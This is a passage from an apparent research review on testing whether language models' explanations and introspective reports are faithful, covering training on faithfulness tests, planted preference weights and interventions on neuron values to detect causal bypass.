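The cases cover three small models and two sets of questions. Transfer between the editing tests is modest, since about half of the cases would improve by chance. Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning test as the more reliable training target, but all the gains were small, averaging between 0.013 and 0.020 on scales spanning at least 0 to 1.

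Training a model for one test can also lower its score on another. Training on added mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on the added-mistakes test by changing its answer when the reasoning changes, and on the rewording test by keeping its answer, so training on the first may teach it to react to any edit.

Combining models trained on different tests gave larger effects. In one combination, cutting the reasoning short lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.38, compared with 0.12 for the untrained model. Rewording moved the probability by 0.04, up from 0.02. The combined model reacted slightly more to harmless edits, but the main change was that it depended more on its written reasoning. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, this is causal rather than explanatory faithfulness. Sun and colleagues accordingly claim to measure whether the tests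 agree, not whether they are valid.

### Planted causes

A score kept out of training is better evidence of faithfulness than the score used in training, but related tests can share a weakness. For instance, all three of Doi and colleagues' styles reward finding a word whose removal or replacement changes the answer. Researchers can also give a model a known reason for its decisions and see whether it reports that reason.

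In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five features, such as ceiling height and natural light. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 choices by each decision-maker without showing it the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, GPT-4o gave weights that correlated at 0.54 with those inferred from its choices. Without this training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense can't explain the result.

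Plunkett and colleagues then trained the model on the true weights of half the decision-makers and tested it on the other half, where the correlation rose to 0.74. For new characters with no planted weights, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This result is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o may use the same general knowledge to guess which cereal Jean Valjean would choose and what he cares about. They also acknowledge that learning the choices could have taught the model to state matching weights without introspection.

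*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for a physical link between preferences planted in models and the models' reports of them. In models that reported their preferences faithfully, the preference was represented in the same parts of the network that seemed to produce the report. The method can distinguish groups of models but can't yet be used to judge a single model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to report behaviours they had picked up in earlier training, but left open whether they do so by introspection.

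### Changing the cause and watching the report

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as genuine only if it changes when the internal property it describes changes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to very simple reports, such as reports of one neuron's activation in a small Llama model.

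After ordinary training, the model's reports of the neuron's value were accurate on new texts. But when the researchers overwrote the value while the model was running, its reports often didn't match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The model had learned to estimate the value from other signals rather than from the neuron itself. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

To prevent this, they overwrote the neuron with random values during training and required the model to report those values. The model's reports then matched the random values much more closely. Its reports of natural values also improved, most of all on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the new test. The improvement did not extend to neurons or layers that were absent from training.

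*Can LLMs Introspect?* recommends an easier check: testing how well a simple classifier does with the input alone. In one earlier study, language models had to predict whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt dominated their internal processing. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time on one version of this three-way task. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time, so Llama's accuracy was not evidence that it had consulted its internal state. The same check would show how much of Cheah and colleagues' result a classifier could match by learning which questions have answers that are easy to sway.

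Overwriting the cause is the more direct test, but researchers must be able to locate the cause and set it to a chosen value. They can do that for a neuron, but not yet for the causes of most decisions people want explained, such as a model's rejection of a job applicant.
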